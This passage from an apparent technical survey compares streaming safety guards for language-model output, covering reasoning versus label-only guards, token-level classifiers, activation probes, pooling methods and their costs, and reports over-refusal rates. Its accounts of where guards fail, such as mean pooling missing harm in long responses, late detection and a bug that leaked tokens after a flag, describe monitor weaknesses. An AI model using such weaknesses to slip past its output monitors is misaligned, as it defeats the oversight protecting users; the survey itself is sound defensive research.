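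Na also trained a small classifier on the guard's internal state at the moment of the verdict, then applied it to earlier points in the chain. Its average confidence that the text was harmful was about 0.67 both early and late, which Na interprets as a sign that the verdict is settled before the chain begins. However, in *Reasoning's Razor*, a study from Apple, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) found evidence that the chain can move a verdict, sometimes in the wrong direction. They measured the probability of an "unsafe" verdict after each token of the chain. Averaged over false alarms, it climbed steadily, and for one harmless input it rose from 9% to 99%.

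This matters most for operators who need few false alarms. Chegini and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on GuardReasoner's data and tested it on nine sets of prompts and responses. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it caught 76.9% of unsafe items at the default threshold but also flagged 15.3% of safe ones. When they tightened the threshold until only 1% of safe items were flagged, it caught 13.8% of unsafe items with reasoning and 40.0% without.

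This happens because a chain of reasoning pushes scores towards 0 or 1, so wrong verdicts come with almost as much confidence as right ones and no threshold separates them. In the earlier hypothetical of 10,000 live responses, 100 of them unsafe, a 1% false positive rate means 99 false alarms with or without the chain, but the guard catches about 14 unsafe responses with it and 40 without it. Na found a similar gap, with recall of 10.1% for the reasoning guard and 44.8% for LeanGuard. The gap narrows at looser thresholds. In Chegini and colleagues' tests on detecting false statements, averaging the scores from both modes recovered much of the loss, but this requires running both.

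### Custom policies and images

Na's comparison covers guards fine-tuned to imitate written reasoning, tested on benchmarks with a fixed definition of harm. It excludes models like gpt-oss-safeguard. Na expects written reasoning to help when a policy has several steps or rules that combine.

Sreedhar and colleagues' results support that expectation. On two benchmarks with custom policies, the label-only guard averaged 84.5, the guard that reasoned in one sentence 85.4, and the full reasoning guard 87.8. Nearly all of the full reasoning guard's gain came from CoSA, where the score rose from 81.8 to 88.2. CoSA's policies can contradict ordinary safety rules, for example by allowing slurs in a game. Label-only guards can also be sensitive to the order of a policy's rules. *LPG* (2026) reports that reordering the rules alone changed the accuracy of one such guard, DynaGuard, by up to 7.4 points.

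Training can replace some of this reasoning. Lin and colleagues tested guards on e-commerce rules added at run time. Qwen3-8B, a general model, scored 49 without a chain of thought and 92 with one. YuFeng-XGuard, built on the same model and trained on invented rules, scored 91 with a verdict in its first token, while the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 77. When the rules widened or narrowed existing categories, YuFeng-XGuard scored 75, against 71 for Qwen3-8B with a chain of thought and 67 for gpt-oss-safeguard. Alibaba built both tests, which probably resemble YuFeng-XGuard's training data more than another organization's policy would. A chain of thought still seems the safer choice for a policy unlike anything in the training data.

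The evidence is less clear for images. Na's second paper introduces ResponseGuard, a label-only guard with two billion parameters. It averaged 77.3 on harmful responses, against 76.6 for GuardReasoner-VL, a reasoning guard with three billion parameters. On prompts it trailed 75.9 to 78.7, and most of the gap came from images. On one set of harmful images, ResponseGuard scored 65.5 and GuardReasoner-VL scored 70.9.

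Na suspects the image encoders, which neither team retrained, and notes that GuardReasoner-VL gave image tokens about 6% of its attention when it reached its verdict. An even spread would have given them 47%. Weak encoders could explain why both guards struggle with images, but they would explain the gap between the two only if one encoder were better than the other, which Na did not test. The guards also have different base models, so neither the win on responses nor the loss on prompts isolates the effect of the written reasoning.

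### What a chain costs during a stream

The price of a chain depends a great deal on how researchers measure it.

| Guard | Without chain | With chain | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner 8B | 17 tokens, 14 ms | 260 tokens, 36 ms | One H100 |
| NVIDIA study, 8B | 19 ms | 51 ms, or 26 ms with one sentence | Eight A100s |
| ARBITER | 67 ms | 664 ms | One H100 |
| ResponseGuard 2B and GuardReasoner-VL 3B | 0 tokens, 68 ms | 238 tokens, 10.1 s | One RTX A6000 |

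ARBITER, from *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), writes an argument that the text is safe, then one that it is unsafe, and then weighs the two. The first two rows are averages over many inputs processed at once, and a single chain of 260 tokens takes longer than 36 milliseconds on one H100. These averages are useful for estimating how much hardware an operator needs, but someone watching a streamed response waits for a single verdict, and the last row is closer to that wait.

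If a guard checks a 6,000-token response after each 25-token sentence, it runs 240 checks. At 260 tokens of reasoning per check, it writes about 62,000 tokens, ten times as many as the generating model. It can reuse its stored processing of the earlier text, but it has to write new reasoning each time because a new sentence can change the verdict. Checking after every token would take 1.56 million tokens.

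Reasoning also delays the verdict. If a verdict takes ten seconds, the generating model has written another 400 tokens by the time it arrives. At ARBITER's 0.66 seconds, the guard would be only about 27 tokens behind, so a fast reasoning guard could keep up with sentence-by-sentence checks if the operator paid for the computation. Limiting each reasoning chain to one sentence would cut the guard's output to about 3,600 tokens. Neither option is practical for checking every token.

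A guard that outputs only a label uses little enough compute to run repeatedly. Na ran ResponseGuard after each sentence of harmful answers, and it stopped 95.0% of them before the end, typically 7% of the way through. It also interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers, a rate few products could accept. The stops came early partly because harmful answers in the test data are usually recognizable in the first sentence or two. LeanGuard also matched GuardReasoner while reading at most 512 tokens, so these results are little evidence of how such guards perform on long text, where Chen and colleagues found that guards miss far more harmful content.

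OpenAI limits how often it runs Safety Reasoner by first using smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content it should assess. It also sometimes runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously. Even so, according to Maginative, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of the company's total compute in recent launches. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

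Other developers are trying to keep the intermediate steps without writing them out. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes a guard that trains on written rationales at first, then learns to compress them into internal states. LR-Guard, from *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), processes all its hidden steps in a single pass, then generates a short verdict. If a reviewer asks for the reasoning, a second component reconstructs it as text. This happens after the verdict and doesn't affect it, so it adds no delay, but the reviewer has to trust that the reconstruction matches what the guard computed.

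## Guards that score the text token by token

A token-level guard scores the response after each new token, without writing out a verdict. Like other language models, it processes text from left to right and computes a hidden state at each token, a long list of numbers that encodes the text so far. A small added layer, called a value head or classification head, turns the hidden state into a probability of harm. Because a hidden state doesn't depend on later tokens, the guard can keep its earlier work in memory and process only the new token to produce a score for the whole response so far.

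Training such a guard is harder than running it because most datasets label whole responses, while a token-level guard needs a target for every token. Anthropic, Alibaba and the Japanese company SB Intuitions each supplied these targets in a different way. Their guards are separate models that read only text, while others, such as *PGuard* (2026), read the hidden states of the generating model.

### Anthropic's output classifier

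*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system Anthropic built to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a dangerous field. Anthropic trained one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output, using examples that a language model generated from a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. The version it tested most thoroughly on ordinary traffic covered chemical weapons.

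The output classifier learns to predict, from any prefix, whether the complete response will be harmful. Every prefix of a harmful response has the target 1, and every prefix of a harmless response has the target 0. For a response of T tokens, the training loss is:

loss = λ × L_text + Σ BCE(y, p_k), summed over k = 1 to T

Here y is the label of the complete response and p_k is the classifier's probability of harm after k tokens. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as p_k moves away from y. L_text is the ordinary next-word prediction loss, which the team added with weight λ to regularise training.

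Under these targets, even the first word of a harmful response that opens with "Certainly, here is" is labeled "harmful". Many harmless responses open the same way and are labeled "harmless", so over many examples the classifier does best by predicting the share of responses with that opening that turn out harmful.

A response can't restart once the classifier stops it, so the decision to stop depends on the highest score so far. If the first three scores are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3, the running maximum is 0.7. Training on this maximum improved the classifier, but this can be unstable because only the highest-scoring token contributes to each update. The team therefore began with the plain scores and shifted to the running maximum over the first three quarters of training.

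Sharma and colleagues also trained classifiers that predict a verdict as the next token after a template, as Llama Guard does. These were more accurate than the value head on both inputs and outputs, although the difference was smaller on outputs. The team suggests that predicting words is closer to what a language model already knows, and that a value head's new parameters can overfit. They used next-token prediction for the input classifier, which reads a finished text. For outputs they chose the value head despite its lower accuracy, because it made streaming simpler to implement. A classifier with a template would have to process the template's closing question again after each new token, while a value head needs no extra tokens.

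The finished classifiers, both built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, guarded the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a test that used jailbreak techniques absent from training, they cut the share of successful attempts from 86% to under 5%. They raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. An earlier prototype had withstood an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attacks by outside testers, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

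Those jailbreak results come from complete outputs, so the team separately tested whether the output classifier stops harmful responses early enough. They took 10,000 outputs from jailbreak attempts, cut off each blocked output at the token that triggered the classifier, and had a language model judge whether the remaining text contained harmful information. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of attempts, the user would already have received harmful information. This approach probably works better for chemical weapons than for most topics, because a useful answer takes many tokens, while a slur takes only one or two.

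The software around a classifier can also fail to stop a response promptly after the classifier flags it. During the prototype test, a bug let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after a flag, and one participant at first appeared to have found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's next system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), uses classifiers that evaluate the output together with the input, and small classifiers that read the generating model's activations.

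### How Qwen3Guard-Stream learns where harm begins

The Qwen team trained Qwen3Guard-Stream to detect the point at which a response has become unsafe. It starts from Qwen3 and adds two heads to the hidden state h of the last layer, one for prompts and one for responses. Each head makes the same calculation with its own weights:

x = LayerNorm(W_pre h)

risk = softmax(W_risk x)

category = softmax(W_cat x)

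The W terms are weights that the guard learns in training. LayerNorm rescales the numbers, and softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. The risk output covers three levels: safe, controversial and unsafe. The category output covers the types of harm. The guard classifies the prompt as a whole before the response starts, then scores every token of the response.

The guard reads text as tokens from Qwen3's vocabulary. If the generating model uses a different tokenizer, Qwen tells developers to convert its output to Qwen3 tokens and feed them to the guard as they arrive.

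To create labels for the response head, the team started with responses that already had an unsafe or controversial label and searched each one for its first harmful token. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes this procedure:

1. Cut the response after a token to get a prefix.
2. Have several language models continue that prefix to a complete response. Each continuation is called a rollout.
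3. Run Qwen3Guard-Gen, the response-level guard, on every completed response. The prefix fails this test if at least 85% of them are unsafe or controversial.
4. Show the prefix alone to a second judge, the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B, with instructions to assess the text as it stands and not to predict what follows.
5. Find the first token at which the prefix fails both tests. This boundary token and all later tokens take the response's original label, and all earlier tokens count as safe.

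The team chose the 85% threshold because it agreed well with human annotations in pilot experiments. They added the second judge because, in rollouts, language models may continue even a harmless prefix with harmful text, especially if the user asked for something harmful.

Suppose a user writes, "My neighbour's parcel came to my house by mistake. How can I make money from it?" The model answers, "You could take it to a pawnshop. Good luck!" The numbers in the table are invented, with 16 rollouts for each prefix and each word counted as one token.

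| Latest word | Unsafe rollouts | Fails the 85% test? | Second judge, prefix only | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | 5 of 16 (31%) | No | Safe | Safe |
| could | 7 of 16 (44%) | No | Safe | Safe |
| take | 9 of 16 (56%) | No | Safe | Safe |
| it | 11 of 16 (69%) | No | Safe | Safe |
| to | 14 of 16 (88%) | Yes | Safe | Safe |
| a | 15 of 16 (94%) | Yes | Safe | Safe |
| pawnshop | 16 of 16 (100%) | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe (boundary token) |
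| Good luck! | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Unsafe |

Rollouts alone would put the boundary at "to", although "You could take it to" could still end harmlessly, for example with the neighbour's front door. The second judge moves the boundary to "pawnshop", where the bad advice appears. "Good luck!" gets an unsafe label because each label describes the whole prefix, which by then contains the advice.

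The training loss for a response is the average over its tokens:

L = (1/T) × Σ (L_risk + L_category), summed over all T tokens

L_risk and L_category are cross-entropy losses for the two outputs. L_category applies only where the true label is unsafe or controversial. If a 6,000-token response turns harmful at token 5,500, about 92% of the terms in its average loss come from tokens labeled safe. Those labels are correct, but few terms come from the harmful passage, which matters most.

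In use, the system flags a response only when the guard classifies two consecutive tokens as unsafe or controversial. In the parcel example, a guard that had learned the labels perfectly would mark "pawnshop" and then "Good", and the system would act at "Good". The rule prevents a single stray score from stopping a response, but delays action by one token.

### What the streaming version gives up

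The Qwen team ran both versions on the same benchmarks. The table shows average F1 on English text, using the better of strict and loose mode for each dataset.

| Size | Prompts, Gen | Prompts, Stream | Responses, Gen | Responses, Stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 88.1 | 86.3 | 82.0 | 79.2 |
| 4B | 89.3 | 89.1 | 83.7 | 81.8 |
| 8B | 90.0 | 88.3 | 83.9 | 81.1 |

Across all its tests, the team reports an average loss of about two points and attributes it to the guard seeing only part of the response. That can't explain all of it, because Stream also trails Gen on prompts, which both versions read in full. Some of the loss probably comes from replacing a generated verdict with a classification head, as Sharma and colleagues found with their value head.

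Stream's losses to Gen on responses vary by benchmark. The eight-billion-parameter Stream falls furthest behind on SafeRLHF (64.6 against 70.5) and XSTest (88.9 against 93.7). On the set built from the output of reasoning models, it nearly matches Gen (83.6 against 84.0), and the four-billion-parameter Stream beats its Gen counterpart (85.4 against 84.0). Stream is still competitive with older response-level guards. Without the reasoning set, the largest Stream averages 80.7, compared with 81.4 for WildGuard.

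An F1 score doesn't measure when the guard raised its flag, so the team also tested timing on responses in which annotators had marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence. Stream's first flag fell inside the marked sentence in 86.0% of the 813 plain responses. Detection came within 128 tokens, or just over three seconds at 40 tokens a second, in 66.8% of the 569 responses with reasoning traces. Few sentences run to 128 tokens, so the second criterion is usually more generous, and the guard's timing on traces is probably worse than the two percentages suggest.

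Yu and colleagues, who built a guard that judges sentence by sentence, argue that token-level guards give unstable verdicts because they work from fragments of meaning. They say the problem is worse on reasoning-heavy outputs, where evidence of harm accumulates gradually. The Qwen results partly support this argument. Stream's F1 on reasoning output is about as high as Gen's, but it often detects the harm late.

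### Predicting harm before it appears

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, chose a different target. Their guard, StreamGuard, estimates how harmful the response is likely to become. For a prompt x and the first t tokens of a response, y≤t, they define the target as:

V(x, y≤t) = E[ O(x, y≤t + continuation) ]

O is a safety judge that gives a completed response a score from 0 to 1, and E is the average over the continuations that might plausibly follow. Nobody can list every continuation, so the team estimates the average from M rollouts:

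v(t) = (1/M) × Σ O(x, y≤t + rollout m), summed over m = 1 to M

StreamGuard's training used 16 rollouts for each prefix, four from each of four models: Llama 3 8B and 70B, and Qwen2.5 7B and 72B. Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, in strict mode, served as the judge. StreamGuard passes its hidden state through a single linear layer to get a score between 0 and 1, and training moves that score towards v(t). At the last token, the target is the label of the complete response.

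The parcel example shows how the three kinds of target differ.

| Latest word | Anthropic's classifier | Qwen3Guard-Stream | StreamGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| You | 1 | 0 | 0.31 |
| it | 1 | 0 | 0.69 |
| to | 1 | 0 | 0.88 |
| pawnshop | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Anthropic's method and StreamGuard both train a guard to estimate the chance that a prefix ends in harm. Anthropic's method learns this from the single ending in each training example, while StreamGuard averages over 16 endings for the same prefix, which gives a less noisy target. Kavumba and colleagues could not compare the two guards directly because Anthropic has not released its system.

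The table compares the eight-billion-parameter versions of StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream, with the two-flag rule applied to both and Qwen's guard in strict mode. A stop is "on time" if it comes by the end of the sentence that annotators marked as the first unsafe one.

| | Qwen3Guard-Stream | StreamGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1, six response benchmarks | 80.4 | 81.9 |
| Stopped on time, 813 unsafe responses | 89.9% | 92.6% |
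| Stopped late | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Missed | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| False positive rate, XSTest | 4.6% | 4.5% |

StreamGuard misses noticeably fewer unsafe responses with no increase in false alarms on XSTest, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of forecasting. StreamGuard also leads by 1.5 points on prompts, 88.2 to 86.7, where there is no partial response to forecast from. The team trained it on the official training splits of WildGuard's data, Aegis2.0, ToxicChat and BeaverTails, and tested it on their test splits, so some of its advantage probably comes from a better match to the benchmarks' labelling policies.

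The advantage also depends on size. Qwen's four-billion-parameter guard averages 81.0 on responses, better than the larger Qwen guard and level with the three-billion-parameter StreamGuard. At these sizes, StreamGuard still misses fewer unsafe responses (4.8% against 6.3%), but its false positive rate on XSTest is higher (6.0% against 4.9%).

### Can a forecast punish harmless text?

A guard that correctly forecasts harm can stop a response before the user sees any harmful text. Kavumba and colleagues give the example of a response that begins "To build a bomb, first you must". A guard trained to detect a boundary may call this safe because it contains no instructions yet, while StreamGuard should give it a high score.

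If the forecast is wrong, the guard blocks a response for harmful content it would not have contained. If StreamGuard had learned its targets for the parcel example exactly, then at its default threshold of 0.5 it would flag "take" (0.56) and then "it" (0.69), and the system would stop the response at "You could take it". Yet 5 of the 16 rollouts from that point are harmless. One might continue "back to her and hope for a reward". An operator explaining the block to the user could not point to any sentence that broke the policy.

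How often this happens depends on the models that write the rollouts. With continuations from the smaller Llama model alone, StreamGuard stopped 93.8% of unsafe responses on time and had a false positive rate of 5.2% on XSTest. With continuations from the smaller Qwen model alone, the figures were 85.9% and 4.4%. The training target therefore partly reflects how those models behave. A chatbot with stronger safety training might turn a suspicious opening into a warning or a refusal more often than the rollout models do, and the guard would then overestimate the danger.

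Using the most harmful of the 16 rollout scores instead of their average raised on-time stops to 95.1%, but it also raised the false positive rate on XSTest to 6.8% and lowered average F1 on responses to 79.0. Averaging is a reasonable compromise, and forecasting produced no extra false alarms in the tests at the largest size. However, XSTest doesn't include reasoning traces in which a model considers a harmful request at length before rejecting it, and forecasts seem more likely to be wrong on those.

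Guards trained to detect a boundary also block harmless text. In *FreoStream*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) give the example of "how to overdose", which a token-level guard may flag at "overdose" even in a passage about prevention. They sent four sets of harmless but sensitive prompts to GPT-4o and had GPT-5 judge which responses ended in a needless refusal. The needless refusal rate averaged 28.4% with the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream and 11.4% with the eight-billion-parameter version. It averaged 17.1% with the smallest Qwen3Guard-Gen, which read the prompt and the complete response. These figures may include refusals by GPT-4o itself.

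Wang and colleagues use forecasting to clear text that a streaming guard has wrongly flagged. When the guard flags a token, a second copy of the model, with a small add-on for reasoning, predicts a summary of what will follow, then reasons about the prefix and the prediction together to reach its own verdict. The system blocks the response only if both verdicts are unsafe. With a guard of only 0.6 billion parameters, the second check cut the average rate of needless refusals from 28.7% to 7.2%, while the success rate of jailbreak attacks barely changed, from 12.0% to 12.5%.

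The user keeps reading the streamed response while the second check runs. The check's prediction can also be wrong, in which case it releases text that the first guard had correctly flagged. Depending on the product, this may be better or worse than StreamGuard's errors, which can block text that no guard reading it literally would flag.

### Labels for long responses

Labeling every token with rollouts takes a lot of compute because the rollout models have to continue the response from every token. If each continuation ends about where the original response did, 16 rollouts per prefix require roughly 8 × T² generated tokens for a response of T tokens. That is about 2.1 million tokens for a 512-token answer and 288 million for a 6,000-token output. The judge also has to read every completed response.

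Both teams can skip some rollouts. Qwen's procedure needs none for safe responses and none after the boundary token, because all later labels follow from it. Stopping there saves many rollouts when harm comes early, but few when it comes near the end of a long trace. Kavumba and colleagues ran rollouts only for unsafe prompts, assuming that unsafe responses in their data came only from those. On longer responses, they also labelled the opening densely and later positions more sparsely.

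To test how sparse the labels could be, only the first token and then every eighth one were labelled in one version. It averaged the same F1 on responses as the main version (81.9), stopped 93.1% of unsafe responses on time against the main version's 92.6%, and had a nearly identical false positive rate on XSTest. Neighbouring prefixes differ by only a token or two, so their targets are usually similar and most of the labels are redundant.

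Sparse labelling reduces the number of tokens that must be generated, but that number still grows in the same way with output length. Labelling the first 64 tokens of a 6,000-token output and every eighth token after that would still take about 41 million generated tokens. The test is also weak evidence about long outputs, because most of the 813 responses turn unsafe in their first sentence, where even a sparse schedule gives the guard many similar examples. Harm that begins thousands of tokens into a reasoning trace would fall where labels are sparsest.

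A team can reuse StreamGuard's labels for guards built on other models, because Kavumba and colleagues attached each score to a piece of text instead of a token number. They trained a one-billion-parameter Gemma model on scores they had prepared for Llama. It averaged 81.3 on responses, compared with 80.2 for the Llama guard of the same size, and missed 3.5% of the unsafe responses in the timing test, compared with 5.5%. A boundary token also marks a place in the text, so a team could probably convert Qwen's labels in a similar way, with a small error wherever the two vocabularies split a word differently.

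## Guards that read the generating model's activations

As a language model writes a response, each of its layers produces a vector of numbers for every token, called a hidden state or activations. An activation probe is a small classifier trained on these activations. Qwen3Guard-Stream and StreamGuard also classify hidden states, but they run a second language model over the text to compute them, while a probe uses those the generating model has already computed.

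### What a probe costs and what it needs

The simplest probe is linear. After token t, it computes the probability of harm as:

p(t) = σ(w · h(t) + b)

Here h(t) is the list of activations at token t, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a learned constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds b to get a score. The sigmoid function σ turns this score into a probability. A score of 0 becomes 50%, −1 becomes 27%, and 10 becomes more than 99.99%.

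A probe needs about two operations for each activation it reads. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe that reads 46 layers with 4,096 activations each needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

The operator has to run the generating model to read its activations. A company that buys responses through another company's web service receives only text, so it needs a separate guard. Connecting a probe to the software that runs the model can also slow generation if it isn't done carefully. An early version of PGuard, built into the serving program SGLang, cut tokens generated per second by about 5%, partly because the processors had to wait for data transfers and many small operations. Reorganising the work reduced the loss to 2% or less.

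A probe works only on the activations of the model it was trained for, so a new or updated generating model needs a new probe. Training one is fairly quick. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained its probe on 9,000 examples in about an hour. It also found that labelled responses from one model can help train a probe for another. A probe for Qwen3-8B did almost as well when trained on responses from Qwen3-14B as on Qwen3-8B's own, but notably worse when trained on responses from Llama 3.1 8B. Mixing responses from several other models narrowed the gap.

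### From token scores to one verdict

A probe gives one score per token, but the operator needs one verdict. Combining the scores is called pooling, and there are several common ways to do it:

- The mean adds up all the scores and divides by the number of tokens.
- Attention pooling takes a weighted mean. A second list of learned weights, q, gives token t the weight exp(q · h(t)), so the probe can learn to count revealing tokens more heavily.
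- A moving average changes with each token, as A(t) = α × s(t) + (1 − α) × A(t−1), where s(t) is the newest score. The verdict uses the highest value that A reaches.
- A rolling mean averages the last few scores, and the verdict again uses the highest value.
- The maximum is the highest score of any single token.

Suppose a response contains a 20-token harmful passage, and a probe scores each of those tokens +10 and every other token −1. The guard flags the response if the mean score is above 0. In a 100-token response, the mean is (200 − 80)/100 = 1.2, so the guard flags it. In a 10,000-token response with the same passage, the mean is (200 − 9,980)/10,000 ≈ −0.98, close to the −1 for harmless text. The guard misses the passage in any response of 220 tokens or more.

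The table adds the other methods and a harmless text in which one stray token scores +10. For attention, the assumption is that any token scoring +10 gets 55 times the weight of the others.

| Pooling method | 20 harmful tokens in 100 | 20 harmful tokens in 10,000 | One stray token in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.20 | −0.98 | −1.00 |
| Attention | 9.25 | 0.09 | −0.94 |
| Highest rolling mean, 16 tokens | 10.00 | 10.00 | −0.31 |
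| Highest moving average, α = 0.5 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 4.50 |
| Maximum | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

Attention pooling only delays the problem, and in this example it fails just past 11,000 tokens. The maximum doesn't weaken as the response gets longer, but a single token makes it flag the harmless text. If a probe wrongly gives a high score to one safe token in 100,000, and these errors are independent, the maximum flags about 0.1% of harmless 100-token responses and about 10% of harmless 10,000-token ones. A rolling mean gets both cases right here, although two wrongly high-scoring tokens in the same window would make it flag harmless text.

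The best way to combine token scores also depends on whether the evidence is concentrated or spread out. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. Identifying these often requires the whole conversation. Their probes read layer 31 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Attention, the plain mean and a mean weighted by the scores themselves worked better than the maximum and the rolling mean. Using only the last token's score did poorly throughout.

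At a false positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model they tried as a monitor. They concluded that neither probes nor most of the language models could work alone where false alarms directly affect users.

### Comparing the designs

Probe designers differ mostly in how they get from labels on whole responses to a training target for each token.

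*ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) attaches a small neural network to the last layer of a chatbot to classify each token. In training, every token starts with the label of its whole prompt or response. The method keeps an average hidden state for each class, taken from the tokens that the network classifies most confidently, and shifts each token's label towards the class with the closer average. Neutral words in an unsafe response can therefore lose their unsafe label. On two response benchmarks, ShieldHead averaged an F1 of 84.3, against 84.1 for WildGuard. On 30 conversations with hand-labelled tokens, it scored 84.7, but a guard that called every token unsafe would have scored 78.6, because 65% of the tokens were unsafe.

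Kelp reads one middle layer and passes it to a recurrent network, which carries a memory from token to token. Its training assumes that responses start safe and may become harmful. The first 10 tokens get the label "safe" and the last 10 get the label of the response. Between them, the loss penalises abrupt changes or falls in the risk score. Without this assumption, the recurrent network had an F1 of 84.3 on responses to WildGuard's prompts when judged at the last token, but 50.9 in streaming. With it, the scores were 84.6 and 83.3. If a response is harmful from its first words, the assumption mislabels only the first 10 tokens.

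*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gradually replaces the crude labels with targets built from the guard's own predictions. In the first pass through the training data, every token of a harmful response is labeled 1. After each pass, the method builds a new target that climbs from 0 to 1 at the points where the guard's risk score rose, and later passes rely increasingly on these targets. On one test set, this raised streaming F1 from 87.7 to 93.6 and cut false alarms from 137 to 38, but missed harmful responses rose from 10 to 31.

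ADTGuard also chooses four layers to read for each token, based on the text so far, but this seems to matter less. Adding layer selection to a simple classifier raised its streaming F1 only from 86.05 to 86.09. In the full system, reading one layer gave 91.9 and reading four gave 93.6.

PGuard reads several layers and recalculates how much weight to give each one at every token. Its developers used costlier labels that mark segments within a response. They built one version that scores each token separately and two that carry information forward from earlier tokens, one with moving averages and the other with a recurrent network. On responses, with Qwen3.5-9B as the generating model, the version that scores tokens separately averaged an F1 of 79.5 and the recurrent version 86.0. On the same benchmarks, Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B scored 86.6 and Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B scored 83.0. The versions that carry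 information forward also gave steadier warnings. With moving averages, about 93% of flagged responses kept a high score for at least 50 tokens in a row, compared with 60% to 69% when the guard scored each token separately.

Papers on probes often discuss the Streaming Content Monitor, but it doesn't read the generating model's activations. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, fine-tuned separate Qwen2.5 models that read the text as it is generated. To get token labels, they had a language model label each sentence, then marked every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence as harmful. The monitor stops a response after marking k tokens as harmful, with k between 1 and 10. This count never resets, so false positives could add up in long outputs. A monitor that wrongly marked one safe token in 1,000 would mark six in a harmless 6,000-token response.

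| Guard | What it reads | Labels needed | Size of the added part | Added generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldHead | Last layer | Whole prompts and responses | About 92 million parameters | 0.4 ms per token |
| Kelp | One middle layer | Whole responses | 20 million parameters | 0.42 ms per token |
| ADTGuard | Four layers, chosen for each token | Whole responses | 15.6 million parameters | 2.33 ms per token |
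| PGuard | Several layers, weighted for each token | Segments of responses | 0.03 to 0.41 GiB per processor | Up to 3.1% |
| Streaming Content Monitor | Text only | Sentences, converted to word labels | 0.5 to 7 billion parameters | That of a second model |

A probe's parameter count does not reliably predict its speed. ADTGuard is the smallest of the three probes with reported parameter counts, but it adds more than five times as much delay as Kelp, probably because it performs more steps in sequence for each token. ADTGuard increased the time for a 1,024-token response by 12.4%, compared with 1.9% for Kelp, although the two teams used different hardware.

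Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Kelp's streaming F1 on responses to WildGuard's prompts was 83.3 in its developers' test, which used the chat version of Qwen3-8B, and 60.1 in the ADTGuard comparison, which used the base model. The seven-billion-parameter Streaming Content Monitor had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes) of 97.5 on its developers' own dataset, after reading about 18% of each harmful response. In PGuard's comparison, its F1 averaged 78.2 across eight sets of responses and was 59.0 on one of them, XSTest.

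Most of these tests also use fairly short text. Kelp, ADTGuard and the Streaming Content Monitor were all trained on examples capped at 4,096 tokens, too short to hold a 6,000-token output with visible reasoning.

### How Anthropic trains a probe on whole exchanges

The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* guards Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its training labels cover whole exchanges, each consisting of a prompt and its response.

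In training, Anthropic's first output classifier incurred a penalty whenever it scored the harmless opening of a harmful response as harmless. The newer probe avoids this with a different loss. First, it averages the scores of the last 16 tokens to get a smoothed score z(t). Then it weights each position by how harmful the probe thinks the text is there:

weight(t) = exp(z(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z(k)/τ), summed over all positions k

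loss = Σ weight(t) × BCE(y, σ(z(t))), summed over all positions t

Here y is the label of the exchange, and BCE is the same penalty as in Anthropic's first classifiers. The setting τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, and Anthropic used 1. The two invented exchanges below have 100 positions each. The probe makes reasonable predictions for the first and one bad mistake in the second.

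| Exchange | Label | Loss with equal weights | Loss with Anthropic's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 positions at −3, 20 at +3 | Harmful | 2.45 | 0.08 |
| 99 positions at −3, 1 at +3 | Harmless | 0.08 | 2.46 |

With equal weights, the probe gets a large penalty on the first exchange for correctly scoring the harmless opening as harmless. Anthropic's method gives those 80 positions almost no weight. Scoring every position low wouldn't avoid the penalty, because the weights always add up to 1. If all 100 positions were at −3, the loss would be about 3.05. In the second exchange, the one confident mistake gets 80% of the weight, which suits streaming because a single flag stops the response.

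The probe reads all the layers of the generating model. In use, it replaces the 16-token average with a moving average, which requires storing only one number. Anthropic tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to get past the company's safeguards, with each classifier's threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations. The probe missed about 1.4% of harmful attempts, almost as few as a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and fewer than a text classifier about a third of that size.

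The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers. Combining it with the Haiku classifier worked better than combining the two text classifiers, because the probe's errors overlapped less with theirs. Anthropic truncated these exchanges to 20,000 tokens, so the test doesn't cover very long contexts.

### Staged classifiers at Anthropic

Anthropic uses a cascade in which a guard that needs little compute checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a guard that needs more. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because its flags trigger a second check rather than a refusal.

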